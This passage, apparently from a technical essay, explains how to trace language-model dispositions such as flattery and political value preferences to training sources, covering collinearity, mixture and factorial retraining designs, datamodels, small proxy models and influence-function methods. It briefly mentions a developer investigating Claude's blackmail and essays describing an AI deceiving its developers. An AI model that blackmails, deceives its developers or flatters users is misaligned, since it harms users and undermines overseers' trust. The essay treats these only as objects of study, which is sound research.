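Penn State recommends removing some of the correlated predictors, which is reasonable for prediction. In its example of predicting blood pressure, removing two of the six predictors hardly reduced the accuracy. In attribution, the choice of which source to remove would determine the answer. In the invented example, removing A from the regression gives B an effect of 2.5, and removing B gives A an effect of 5. Both regressions would predict perfectly for corpora with the usual proportions, so accurate predictions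 on more runs of the same kind are no evidence for either attribution.

A source can be predictable from several others together, so checking the correlation between each pair of sources isn't enough. Huang's example is a company whose advertising and promotion spending, added over two successive periods, always came to about 5. No pair of predictors had a correlation above 0.5, but the variance inflation factors of the four spending variables were between 26 and 44.

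### Shares that add up to one

When language-model developers describe a corpus by percentages, that budget is exactly fixed, because the shares must total 100%. If a corpus is 60% web pages, 30% forum posts and 10% customer-service chats, any two shares determine the third. Statisticians call an experiment that varies such shares a mixture experiment. NIST's *What is a mixture design?*, from the US standards institute's handbook, uses the example of metals in a steel alloy and adds that the usual analysis assumes only the proportions matter, not the total amount.

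The shares in every run add up to one, and the column for the baseline is also one in every run. The baseline column is therefore exactly the sum of the share columns, however carefully the developer varies the mixture. NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs* deals with this by multiplying the baseline by the sum of the shares, which changes nothing because the sum is one. The baseline then becomes part of every coefficient:

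new coefficient of source i = baseline + old coefficient of source i

Suppose, for example, that the rates of flattery fit any of these descriptions:

| Baseline | Web pages | Forum posts | Service chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

Every row predicts the same flattery rate for any given mixture, including 20% for the corpus above. Yet forum posts seem to encourage flattery in the top row, have no effect in the middle row and discourage it in the bottom row. The effect of forum posts is therefore defined only relative to the source they replace. In the same data, raising their share by ten percentage points increases the flattery rate by 2 points if they replace web pages and lowers it by 2 points if they replace service chats.

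The differences between coefficients are the same in every row. Gilmour proves the equivalent result for an experiment with two treatments: no constraint on the parameters changes the estimated difference between the treatments, but the effect of either treatment alone cannot be estimated. *Mixture experiments* describes another solution, which is to leave one component out of the regression. That component becomes the reference, and each remaining coefficient is the effect of replacing it with another component. Forum posts will appear to encourage flattery if the analyst leaves out web pages, and to discourage it if the analyst leaves out service chats.

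When the linear model has no separate baseline, as in the top row, each coefficient has a meaning of its own. NIST explains it as the expected result for a pure mixture, which has a single component. You can make yarn from pure polypropylene, but a model trained entirely on service chats would be far from anything a developer would build, and the linear model's prediction for it would probably be wrong.

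NIST's yarn example also shows how badly results for pure materials can predict a blend. The experiment measured elongation, and the fitted values were 11.7 for pure polyethylene and 9.4 for pure polystyrene. If the two simply averaged, an equal blend would come to about 10.6, but its fitted value was 15.3. Replacing half of the polyethylene with polystyrene increased the elongation, even though polystyrene scored lower by itself. Text sources may interact in similar ways, so even a difference between coefficients is reliable only for mixtures close to those someone has tested.

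The constraint disappears if a developer adds forum posts without removing anything, but the measured effect then includes that of a longer training run.

### A theorem about ranking collinear inputs

Collinearity causes a related problem when people explain a predictive model by its input features, such as a loan applicant's income and debt. An attribution method scores each feature by how heavily the model relies on it. If two features are collinear, retraining the model with a different random seed can reverse which one scores higher. A lender that must tell applicants why it rejected them might then cite low income after one training run and high debt after another.

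*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a proof that no way of ranking such features can have three desirable properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features in a collinear group, some model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put either income or debt first; say it puts income first. Because it is stable, it does so for every model, including one that relies more on debt. But a faithful ranking would put debt first for that model, which is a contradiction. The same argument works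 if the ranking puts debt first.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise. The preprint argues that the premise holds when two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them, so that each order is equally likely. If one feature has a larger true effect, the order may be stable in practice despite the correlation. It is unclear how large the difference must be, because two of the preprint's simulations give different results. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the true effects, the order reverses 48% of the time in one simulation and never in the other. The abstract's claim that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore too broad.

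The work is a preprint from May 2026 by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, who list themselves as independent researchers. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and the central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The check is good evidence that the conclusion follows from this premise, but it can't establish that the premise is true of a particular model. The numerical predictions, which they describe as rough, need further assumptions.

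Its remedy, called DASH, gives up completeness. The analyst trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's attribution across them, and reports a tie if two features' averages are too close to distinguish from noise. In simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced how often the order of two features reversed from 16–19% to 3–4%. But the order of the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset still reversed 30% of the time with 25 models, and stopped reversing only with 50.

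### From input features to training sources

The logic of the theorem applies to any ranking, including a ranking of training sources. If source A has the larger effect with one random seed and source B with another, no single ranking without ties can be faithful to both cases. But researchers in this field usually define a source's effect as an average over seeds, so a ranking often doesn't need to be faithful to each one. Someone asking about one particular released model still faces the conflict.

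However, averaging won't help with the runs at the beginning of this section. If the analyst used ridge and counted documents, the average would converge on effects of 1 and 2, with a shrinking margin of error, even if the true effects were 5 and 0. A tie would be just as misleading if the reader took it to mean that the sources had equal effects. Agreement between seeds shows that a procedure gives consistent answers, but those answers could still be wrong.

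The most important difference is that a developer can change the training sources on purpose, whereas a lender can't raise an applicant's income while holding everything related to income constant. For example, the developer can train another model on 3 units of A and no B. Adding that run to the example raises the rank to two. Without noise, a score of 15 on the new run would mean that the effects of A and B are 5 and 0, and a score of 3 would mean that they are 1 and 2. The next section covers designs that remove the correlation in this way.

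The preprint also calculates how many observations are needed when the separation is incomplete, in a simplified case with two correlated causes. The number is proportional to 1/(1 − r)², where r is the correlation that remains after the intervention. If r is zero, the original correlation no longer affects this number. Compared with that case, leaving a correlation of 0.5 requires four times as many observations, and leaving 0.9 requires a hundred times as many. A developer who removes most of B from a corpus but misses a good deal of it could therefore need many more observations than one who removes all of it.

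Some sources are hard to vary separately even on purpose. Huang calls this inherent multicollinearity. In the schools data, for example, schools with excellent facilities but poorly qualified teachers may hardly exist. Similarly, an essay warning that an AI might deceive its developers has to describe an AI deceiving its developers, so no selection of existing documents can include the warnings without the descriptions. Huang suggests looking for more fundamental variables that explain the correlation. Here, that might mean writing new documents that keep the description of deception and vary only whether the author approves of the deception. This would isolate the effect of the author's attitude, but not the effect of the warning as a whole.

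## Separating sources by retraining

When two sources have always occurred together, investigators have to train models on corpora in which they don't to separate their effects. The simplest way is to remove one source and retrain. Investigators can also train on every combination of sources, vary one source's share of the corpus, or train on many random subsets and fit a regression to the results. Companies sometimes retrain their own models for this purpose, as Anthropic did when it investigated Claude's blackmail. But every extra model costs money, and the cheapest design can miss sources that overlap.

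### A two-by-two example

Suppose a company suspects two fine-tuning datasets, A and B, of making its chatbot flatter users. It can test this with a factorial design, training models on all four combinations (neither dataset, A only, B only, and both) and measuring how often they flatter.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5% | 28% |
| With A | 30% | 33% |

Together the datasets raise flattery by 28 points, from 5% to 33%. Yet removing A from the full mixture lowers it by only 5 points, and removing B lowers it by 3. A company that tried just those two removals would account for only 8 of the 28 points and might look for a third source. Models trained with only one of the two datasets show that either one produces most of the increase, since A alone adds 25 points and B alone adds 23.

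The interaction measures the overlap:

interaction = both − A only − B only + neither = 33 − 30 − 28 + 5 = −20

If the two effects added up, the interaction would be zero and the full model would flatter 53% of the time. A negative interaction means the sources are partly redundant, and a positive one means they reinforce each other. Here the company has to remove both datasets to eliminate most of the flattery.

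So far the example assumes that the company knows each rate exactly. Suppose instead that the rate varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the company trains three models per combination. The standard error of a difference between two combinations is then 5 × √(2/3), or about 4 points, which is too large to detect a drop of 5 or 3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting each drop at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 16 models per combination for A's 5-point drop and 44 for B's 3-point drop.

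The same twelve models are enough to detect the overlap, though. The interaction has a standard error of about 6 points, so −20 is more than three standard errors from zero. If the company had used its twelve runs for only the full model and the two removals, four of each, the standard error of a removal would still have been 3.5 points, and the company could not have detected the overlap.

### What each design costs

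The table compares the designs for ten sources. Each configuration is one choice of training data, and the investigator has to train a model on it with several seeds.

| Design | Configurations | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one source at a time | 11 | Whether a source that seems harmless is redundant |
| Train on every combination | 1,024 | What happens at amounts between none and all |
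| Give one source eleven different shares | 11 | The effects of the other nine sources |
| Train on random subsets | At least 11, or 56 to include every pair's interaction | Interactions among three or more sources |

Investigators can also train only a fraction of the combinations, but then some effects become inseparable again. With three sources, a common choice is to train four of the eight combinations: A alone, B alone, C alone and all three. Suppose A does nothing, while B and C each produce 20% flattery, whether alone or together. The four models then flatter 0%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the time. The two trained with A average 10% and the two trained without it average 20%, so A appears to reduce flattery by 10 points. A's effect is perfectly collinear with the interaction between B and C in this design, so training with more seeds won't separate them.

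Varying a source's share of the training data shows how its effect changes with the amount, which removing the source entirely can't show. If flattery rises until the source makes up 20% of the corpus and then levels off, cutting the source from 60% to 30% won't reduce flattery. As in any mixture experiment, the measured effect is relative to whatever data replaces the source.

### Random subsets, drawn by source

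In the random-subset design, an investigator flips a coin for each source, trains a model on the sources that come up heads, measures the behaviour, and repeats. The investigator then fits a regression, called a datamodel, that predicts the behaviour from which sources each model was trained on. Because the coin flips are independent, the sources are uncorrelated on average, so the variance inflation described in the previous section mostly disappears.

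A linear datamodel can still be wrong about redundant sources, as the previous section showed. In the two-by-two example, a datamodel without an interaction term predicts that removing A will cut flattery by 15 points, but the true drop is 5.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure closely related to datamodels, which date from the same year. A training example's average marginal effect is the average change it makes when added to a random subset of the other data. This effect depends on how much of the other data the subsets include. In the two-by-two example, A's average marginal effect is 15 points if the subsets include B half the time, but only 7 if they include B nine times in ten. If the inclusion probability is itself drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley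 value.

Lin and colleagues drew a new inclusion probability for each training run because nobody knows in advance at what subset size an example starts to matter. In one of their tests, the training set contained bad images planted to make a classifier mislabel a picture. Removing a random half of the training data didn't weaken the error at all, so subsets near full size would have revealed nothing. The team fitted the results with lasso, which needs a number of training runs that grows roughly as k × log N if only k of N examples have an effect. This can be far less than N. Lasso is therefore well suited to finding a few planted images but poorly suited to tracing flattery, to which many thousands of documents might each contribute a little.

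The method also works for groups of examples. To trace a disposition to a source, the investigator has to flip one coin per source, including or excluding all of its documents together. Suppose source A has 10,000 documents and the investigator instead flips a coin for each one. The number included averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so it typically varies by only about 1%, and every model sees practically the same amount of A. Estimating the effect of the whole source this way takes 10,000 times as many runs as flipping one coin for the source, for the same precision. The problem is worse when the source is redundant, because half of it may be enough to produce the full behaviour.

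Varying the inclusion probability between runs doesn't solve this if every document in a run has the same probability. Suppose each run uses a single probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 for all documents. The totals from A and B then vary a lot between runs, but they rise and fall together. If each source has 10,000 documents, the correlation between their totals is above 0.999. Drawing a separate probability for each source in each run avoids introducing this collinearity.

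### What has followed datamodels

Fitting a datamodel by brute force takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, so later work has mostly tried to estimate its weights from one or a few trained models. Researchers evaluate these estimates with the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, they train models on new random subsets of the data and take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect. Scores were low for a long time. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) reported a best score of about 0.21 on a large collection of photographs. They attributed the low score to weak estimation methods and randomness in training.

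Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) got much better results with *MAGIC*, which fixes the order of the data and the starting parameters so that the same data always produce the same model. It then calculates exactly how the model's output would respond to tiny changes in the weight of each example. (The next section explains these calculations.) When they removed random 1% subsets of the instruction data for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Because the randomness is fixed, the predictions apply to one particular model, whereas a datamodel fitted to many runs predicts what a new training run would produce on average.

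This is impressive, but it doesn't replace retraining with a source removed. Removing a random 1% of the data removes about 1% of every large source, so the test is weak evidence of what happens when a whole source is removed. The method also extrapolates linearly from very small changes. If A and B are redundant, slightly reducing either may change almost nothing, and the extrapolation would then miss most of the 28-point drop from removing both.

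### Documents that carry both values

As with the essays about deceptive AI, deletion can't separate two values that appear in the same documents. Suppose a newspaper's advice column praises everyone who writes in and also urges them to obey their parents.

The investigator needs four versions of each column, with both values, only the praise, only the deference, or neither. This restores the two-by-two design within each document. A language model could do the rewriting, but its style would also distinguish the new columns from the originals. It should therefore rewrite the version with both values too, so that the investigator can compare the rewritten versions with one another. Even then, a column without praise may be shorter or colder in other ways, so someone has to check the versions for such differences.

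### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, by Yang Liu and colleagues, applies this idea cleanly by keeping the prompts the same and changing only whose answers the model learned. The researchers compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they used questions from American opinion surveys on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

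The researchers used half the questions for training, each in 25 wordings, which made 2,500 examples for party. For each pair of groups, they built eleven corpora in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They trained three base models of seven or eight billion parameters along the five paths described in the first section, which produced 495 final models for the main comparison. They could train this many models because they adjusted only a small set of added parameters on small corpora.

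Their agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, counting only answers that match one of the two groups. Amplification is how many points further the score leans toward the majority group than the corpus does. If 60% of the examples have Democratic answers and the model's agreement with Democrats is 75%, the amplification is 15 points. The table averages their results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points.

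| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their corpus, by an amount that depended heavily on the training path. The last two paths use the same methods on the same data, so the gap between them comes from the order. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so sure of its answers that it gives nearly the same one every time. GRPO learns from differences in reward between a model's own answers, so it would then have little to learn from. The one exception to the exaggeration was Qwen trained on the education questions with DPO last, which came out 6 points less lopsided than its corpus.

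On questions outside the training set, the models still leaned towards the group with the larger share, but less than the corpus did. The lean stopped growing once the mixture was more unequal than about 70:30.

Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that had learned a 60:40 split perfectly would still choose the more common answer every time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every path, most of all after SFT alone, though it didn't vanish. It also shrank when the models wrote out their reasoning first, enough that agreement roughly followed the mixture.

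A more serious doubt is that the models may not have learned opinions at all. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. A model that had learned to favour Democratic views should favour them wherever they appear in the list, so the models seem to have learned in large part to prefer high or low option numbers. The researchers point out that ordinary chat models are also sensitive to the order of options, but that doesn't make the preference in this study more like a value.

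The design also has its own collinearity. Because the size of the corpus is fixed, Democratic answers become more common only as Republican ones become rarer, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Amplification persisted when the researchers diluted the opinions with up to five times as many exam questions, but the ratio between the groups stayed the same within each comparison. To separate the effects, someone would have to vary the number of Democratic answers while holding the number of Republican ones constant.

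### What later training can undo

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues first gave models a party preference and then tried to remove it. They started with eleven SFT models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and put each through a final training stage with each of the eleven mixtures.

Another round of SFT removed every preference. All eleven models reached equal agreement with the two parties when the final corpus was somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic. After DPO on a balanced corpus, the models stayed close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement. When the training path included both DPO and GRPO, some models never reached it, whatever the final mixture. With GRPO last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models failed to reach it. With DPO last,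 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen models and no OLMo models failed.

SFT appeared to overwrite values that DPO and GRPO preserved, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. SFT ran at a learning rate forty times higher than the other two, so each step could move the parameters much further. The longer paths also included two stages on the original mixture before the final stage, so their preferences may have been harder to remove because the models had trained on it for longer. The comparison does hold for the training recipes the researchers used, and developers usually do give DPO a lower learning rate.

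### Equal scores, different histories

Two models can reach the same score through different training, and Liu and colleagues looked for hidden differences between such models. They tried to push each of 297 Llama models trained on the party questions towards the party it favoured less. The flip rate is the share of answers matching the favoured party that switched to the other party's answer. The table covers the models that had three training stages and favoured Democrats after the last one, sorted by what they had favoured after the first.

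| First preference | Models | Prompt endorses the other answer | Prompt orders the other answer | Half of the last stage's update removed | Training on 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31 | 14% | 54% | 8% | 41% |
| Democratic | 43 | 2% | 11% | 6% | 28% |
| Republican | 12 | 5% | 6% | 57% | 83% |

The models that began as Republican resisted arguments in a prompt as firmly as models that were Democratic from the start. Models that began as neutral were much easier to sway this way. The Republican models' switch to Democratic answers was still shallow. Halving the last stage's change to the parameters reversed more than half of those answers, and a little more training reversed most of them.

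"Favoured Democrats" covers any agreement score above 60%, so these models weren't exactly equal to begin with. But models that ended within ten points of the middle showed the same difference in response to prompts. An instruction in the prompt flipped 38% of answers if the model had been neutral from the start, compared with 1% if it had first leaned Republican and 4% if it had first leaned Democratic. The Qwen and OLMo models also showed all four of these patterns. A fifth intervention, which alters the model's internal activations as it runs, gave different results across the base models.

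The intervention gave a new kind of evidence for attribution, because it separated training histories that more survey questions of the same sort would never have separated. Some of the difference is visible without any intervention, in the probabilities the models gave their answers. After training on balanced corpora, models with only SFT were very unsure of their choices, while models with DPO and then GRPO were almost certain. However, nobody has shown that the method can use a model's responses to identify a history the investigator doesn't already know.

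The study's last experiment affects which sources an investigator should list. The researchers had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 maths, commonsense or exam questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. On questions covered in the original training, the smaller models' agreement differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average, compared with 63 points for the models that wrote the answers. The effect is small, but it went in the same direction for every kind of question and every smaller model. An investigator who removed every document about politics would still have left these answers in the training data.

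### Changing the data and the algorithm separately

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* varied training methods on data that always contrasted one group's answer with another's. In *Value Drifts*, Mehar Bhatia and colleagues asked whether the data or the algorithm explains why preference optimisation usually changes a model's values so little. They gave their models 550 questions on eleven contested topics at many points in training, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

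They first varied only the SFT data. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model, hardly changed its neutrality but made it 15 points more supportive. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. It is therefore true here that SFT sets the model's values, but incomplete, because the values depend on which SFT dataset is used.

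When studying preference optimisation, the researchers noticed that the better and worse answers in two popular datasets usually took the same stance and differed in style. They wrote new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, then trained once with the supporting answers marked as better and once with the labels swapped. DPO had raised support for immigration by 2 points on one of the popular datasets, but raised it by 53 on the new pairs. SimPO, a variant that doesn't compare the model with an earlier version, raised it by 15, and PPO, an older RL method, did not change it.

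So neither the data nor the algorithm alone explains the result. DPO changes values a great deal if the pairs differ in values, while PPO barely changes them even then. This is partly because PPO includes a penalty for straying from the earlier model, and values changed more when the researchers lowered it. Training on ordinary data also sometimes changed values substantially. On one popular dataset, SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, a larger change than it produced on immigration with pairs designed to shift values.

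These results fit those of Liu and colleagues, whose DPO pairs also differed in values and produced strong preferences. An effect credited to a training stage also depends on the data and settings used in that stage, and may disappear if either changes.

### Small models as stand-ins

Hundreds of training runs are feasible for a short fine-tuning stage, but not for pretraining a large model. Developers therefore often compare datasets on small proxy models and assume that the large model will respond the same way.

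Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether small models could serve as proxies for large ones. They trained models of different sizes on ten corpora, including scientific papers, books and Wikipedia, and measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on six kinds of test text. The small models had 57 million parameters and used 1/175 as much computing power as the largest, which had 760 million. Across the ten corpora, the small models' losses accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the large models' losses on four of the test sets, 89% on a fifth and 65% on the sixth, a reading-comprehension test called SQuAD. Proxies with 40 million parameters were unreliable on SQuAD and on a trivia test.

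The small proxy models were sometimes informative even when they did no better than chance. On two multiple-choice tests, their losses still rose and fell with those of the large model. Measuring probabilities instead of answers may also help with dispositions. A tiny model can't flatter convincingly, but an investigator can measure the probability it assigns to a flattering reply relative to a frank one, and see how that changes with the training data. Losses on test text can't show whether this predicts flattery in a large chatbot.

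The proxy's learning rate matters too. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) drew on more than 20,000 training runs and found that small models trained at ordinary learning rates can rank data mixtures quite differently from large ones. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.92 for all three model designs in the study. A developer who keeps the usual settings and changes only the data between runs may therefore pick the wrong data.

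Values call for more caution than either study suggests, because the three base models that Liu and colleagues used responded differently to the same data despite being about the same size. SFT followed by GRPO amplified the party imbalance by 11 points in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but by only 2 in Qwen. That difference is too large to attribute to seeds, across which agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points. A small proxy is therefore best used to choose which sources to test on the large model, and it should preferably be a small version of that same model.

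## Estimating influence from gradients

An investigator who can't retrain a model hundreds of times can estimate influence from the gradients of a single trained model. The standard tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects an estimate. Machine-learning researchers revived it in 2017. It gives each training example a score that predicts how the model's behaviour would change without that example. The prediction extrapolates from a tiny change in the data, so it is least reliable for large, overlapping sources, which are the most likely causes of a broad disposition.

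### Pushes and curvature

At the end of training, the examples are in balance. Each one pushes the parameters towards values that would fit it better, and the pushes cancel. If one example loses a little of its weight, the rest no longer cancel, and the parameters move until they do. The influence function estimates how far they move and how much the behaviour changes as a result. The calculation combines three things:

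- The gradient of the behaviour has one number per parameter, giving how fast the behaviour rises as that parameter increases. The behaviour has to vary smoothly, so a judge's yes-or-no verdict won't do, but the log-probability of a flattering reply will.
- The gradient of the training example is the same list for the model's loss on that example. The example pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, towards a lower loss.
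- The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the data hold the parameters firmly and a push moves them little. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns a push into a movement.

For a group of examples S out of N training examples:

predicted change on removing S = (1/N) × (gradient of behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (sum of the loss gradients in S)

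The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its minimum. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. In practice, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes, researchers take the gradients at the parameters where training stopped and replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature. For a model with a billion parameters, either matrix also has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert directly.

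### A model with one parameter

In an invented example, a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on a training value x is ½(θ − x)², so training sets θ to the mean of the training values. Sources A and B each contribute ten values of 1, and the other 80 of the 100 values are 0, so θ is 0.20. The behaviour of interest is the value of θ.

The gradient of the behaviour and the Hessian are both 1. Each 1 in the data has a loss gradient of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and each 0 has a gradient of 0.2. These gradients sum to zero, since 20 × (−0.8) + 80 × 0.2 = 0. Removing the ten 1s from A should therefore change θ by 10 × (−0.8) / 100 = −0.08.

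| Values removed | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| A single one | −0.0080 | −0.0081 |
| All of A | −0.08 | −0.089 |
| All of B | −0.08 | −0.089 |
| A and B | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| All 80 zeros | +0.16 | +0.80 |

The prediction is very accurate for a single value and gets worse as the group grows. Removing values also removes the curvature they contributed, so θ moves more easily, but the formula still uses the curvature of all 100. In this example, the true change is the predicted change divided by the fraction of the data that remains. The formula predicts that removing the twenty ones would change θ by the same amount as removing the eighty zeros, but removing the zeros actually changes it four times as much.

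A and B have identical scores because their values have identical gradients. This is correct, since removing either source has the same effect. But overlap also shrinks the scores. If B had been ten zeros instead, θ would be 0.10 and each of A's ones would have a gradient of −0.9 instead of −0.8. If all 100 values were ones, θ would be 1 and every gradient would be zero. Every score would then be zero, even though the ones are the only reason θ is 1. Similarly, a language model trained on thousands of documents that make the same point may predict that point so well that each of those documents has almost no gradient.

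### What each method changes

The main methods all estimate the movement of the parameters, but they handle the Hessian differently.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Approximates the Hessian layer by layer, using smaller matrices that are cheap to invert |
| TracIn | Drops the Hessian and adds up products of the two gradients at checkpoints saved during training |
| TRAK | Treats the model as linear, compresses the gradients at random and inverts a much smaller matrix |
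| Unrolled differentiation | Follows the effect of an example through the actual training steps |
| MAGIC | Calculates that effect exactly for one fixed training run |

TracIn is simple because it omits the Hessian, but it therefore does not account for how strongly other training examples constrain the parameters. EK-FAC and TRAK approximate this information.

Unrolled methods do not assume that training reached a minimum. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that they estimate how a training example changes the final parameters, so they can account for the learning-rate schedule and for when the model saw the example. Two copies of a document can therefore get different scores if one came early in training and the other late. SOURCE, a version that needs less compute, divides training into segments instead of following every step. *Distributional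 Training Data Attribution* applies unrolling to models trained with different random seeds to predict the distribution of results that retraining would produce.

MAGIC, introduced in the previous section, works backwards from the finished model and adds up what each example contributed at each step. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each quantity measured takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one test image and a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single processor, and they report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. MAGIC loses this advantage when there are many test images, because each needs its own calculation. It is better suited to a disposition, which can be measured as an average over a thousand prompts and is still one quantity with one gradient.

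MAGIC predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data almost perfectly. Its accuracy declined as the removed share grew towards 20%, because even an exact influence function gives only the slope at the starting point, before any data is removed.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples don't make the slope vary wildly. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. One workaround is to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but the calculation then can't measure the influence of the data from those steps.

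In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training data, so training on one example can change the data it generates later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* counts those changes as part of the example's effect. A calculation that holds the recorded data fixed leaves them out.

### Where TRAK loses information

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) work out how much error each of TRAK's approximations introduces. They compare a training example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example, which should be large, with its influence on the prediction for an unrelated example, which should be small.

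TRAK treats the model as linear, which introduces an error about as large as the influence itself. Its scores are therefore poor estimates of the size of an effect, but large influences stay much larger than small ones. The formula TRAK then uses to approximate leaving out one example adds almost no further error.

The random compression is more damaging. It replaces a gradient of d numbers with k random combinations of them. Strong influences shrink in proportion to k/d, but weak ones shrink only in proportion to the square root of k/d. If k is 1% of d, strong influences fall to about 1% of their size and weak ones to about 10%, so an example that had ten times the influence of an unrelated one ends up with about the same influence.

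In a simulated classifier with 200 parameters, the researchers measured the overlap between strong and weak influences by dividing the 5th percentile of the strong ones by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are mostly separate.

| Stage of the calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Linear model | 1.49 |
| Compressed to 75% of the parameters | 1.42 |
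| Compressed to 25% | 0.89 |
| Compressed to 10% | 0.42 |

Tests on real photographs showed a similar pattern. The main theorems apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples. Fine-tuned language models usually have far more parameters than examples, so the exact rates may not apply to them. Even so, TRAK looks better suited to finding a few examples that stand out than to comparing two similar sources.

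### Damping as a ridge penalty

Most implementations use damping, which adds a small number, λ, to each diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. Without damping, the inverse may not exist, or may turn a small gradient into a very large estimated parameter change in a direction that the data barely determine.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters. Ridge regression uses the same kind of penalty, but measures distance from zero. A damped score therefore approximates the effect of removing the source and resuming training from the current model, with the penalty keeping the parameters close to their current values. Retraining from scratch could give a different answer.

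Damping multiplies the movement along a direction with curvature h by h/(h + λ). With λ at 0.1, a well-determined direction with a curvature of 1 has 91% of its undamped movement, and a poorly determined one with a curvature of 0.01 has 9%. This matters when two sources are nearly collinear, because the difference between them may lie mostly in poorly determined directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the behaviour is their sum. Sources A and B both push the first parameter up by 1. A also pushes the second up by 0.05, and B pushes it down by 0.05. The table gives each source's estimated contribution, before division by the number of training examples.

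| Damping λ | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

Without damping, A strongly encourages the behaviour and B discourages it. With heavy damping, both encourage it about equally. The joint contribution barely changes until λ gets large, but the split between the sources, and even the sign of B's effect, depends on the analyst's choice of λ. As in ridge regression, the penalty itself can produce near-equal scores.

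The undamped answer may still be wrong. If the true curvature of the second parameter were 0.02 instead of 0.01, A's undamped contribution would fall from 6.0 to 3.5. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) defends damping as a way to keep the calculation where its approximation holds. Real training also stops before the parameters have moved far in weakly curved directions, and for simple losses, stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. An answer with some damping may therefore be closer to what a developer would get in practice.

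λ is difficult to choose. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) finds that accuracy in predicting the effect of random subsets often rises and then falls as λ increases, and proposes a way to choose λ without retraining. But the λ that best predicts those effects may not divide credit correctly between two similar sources.

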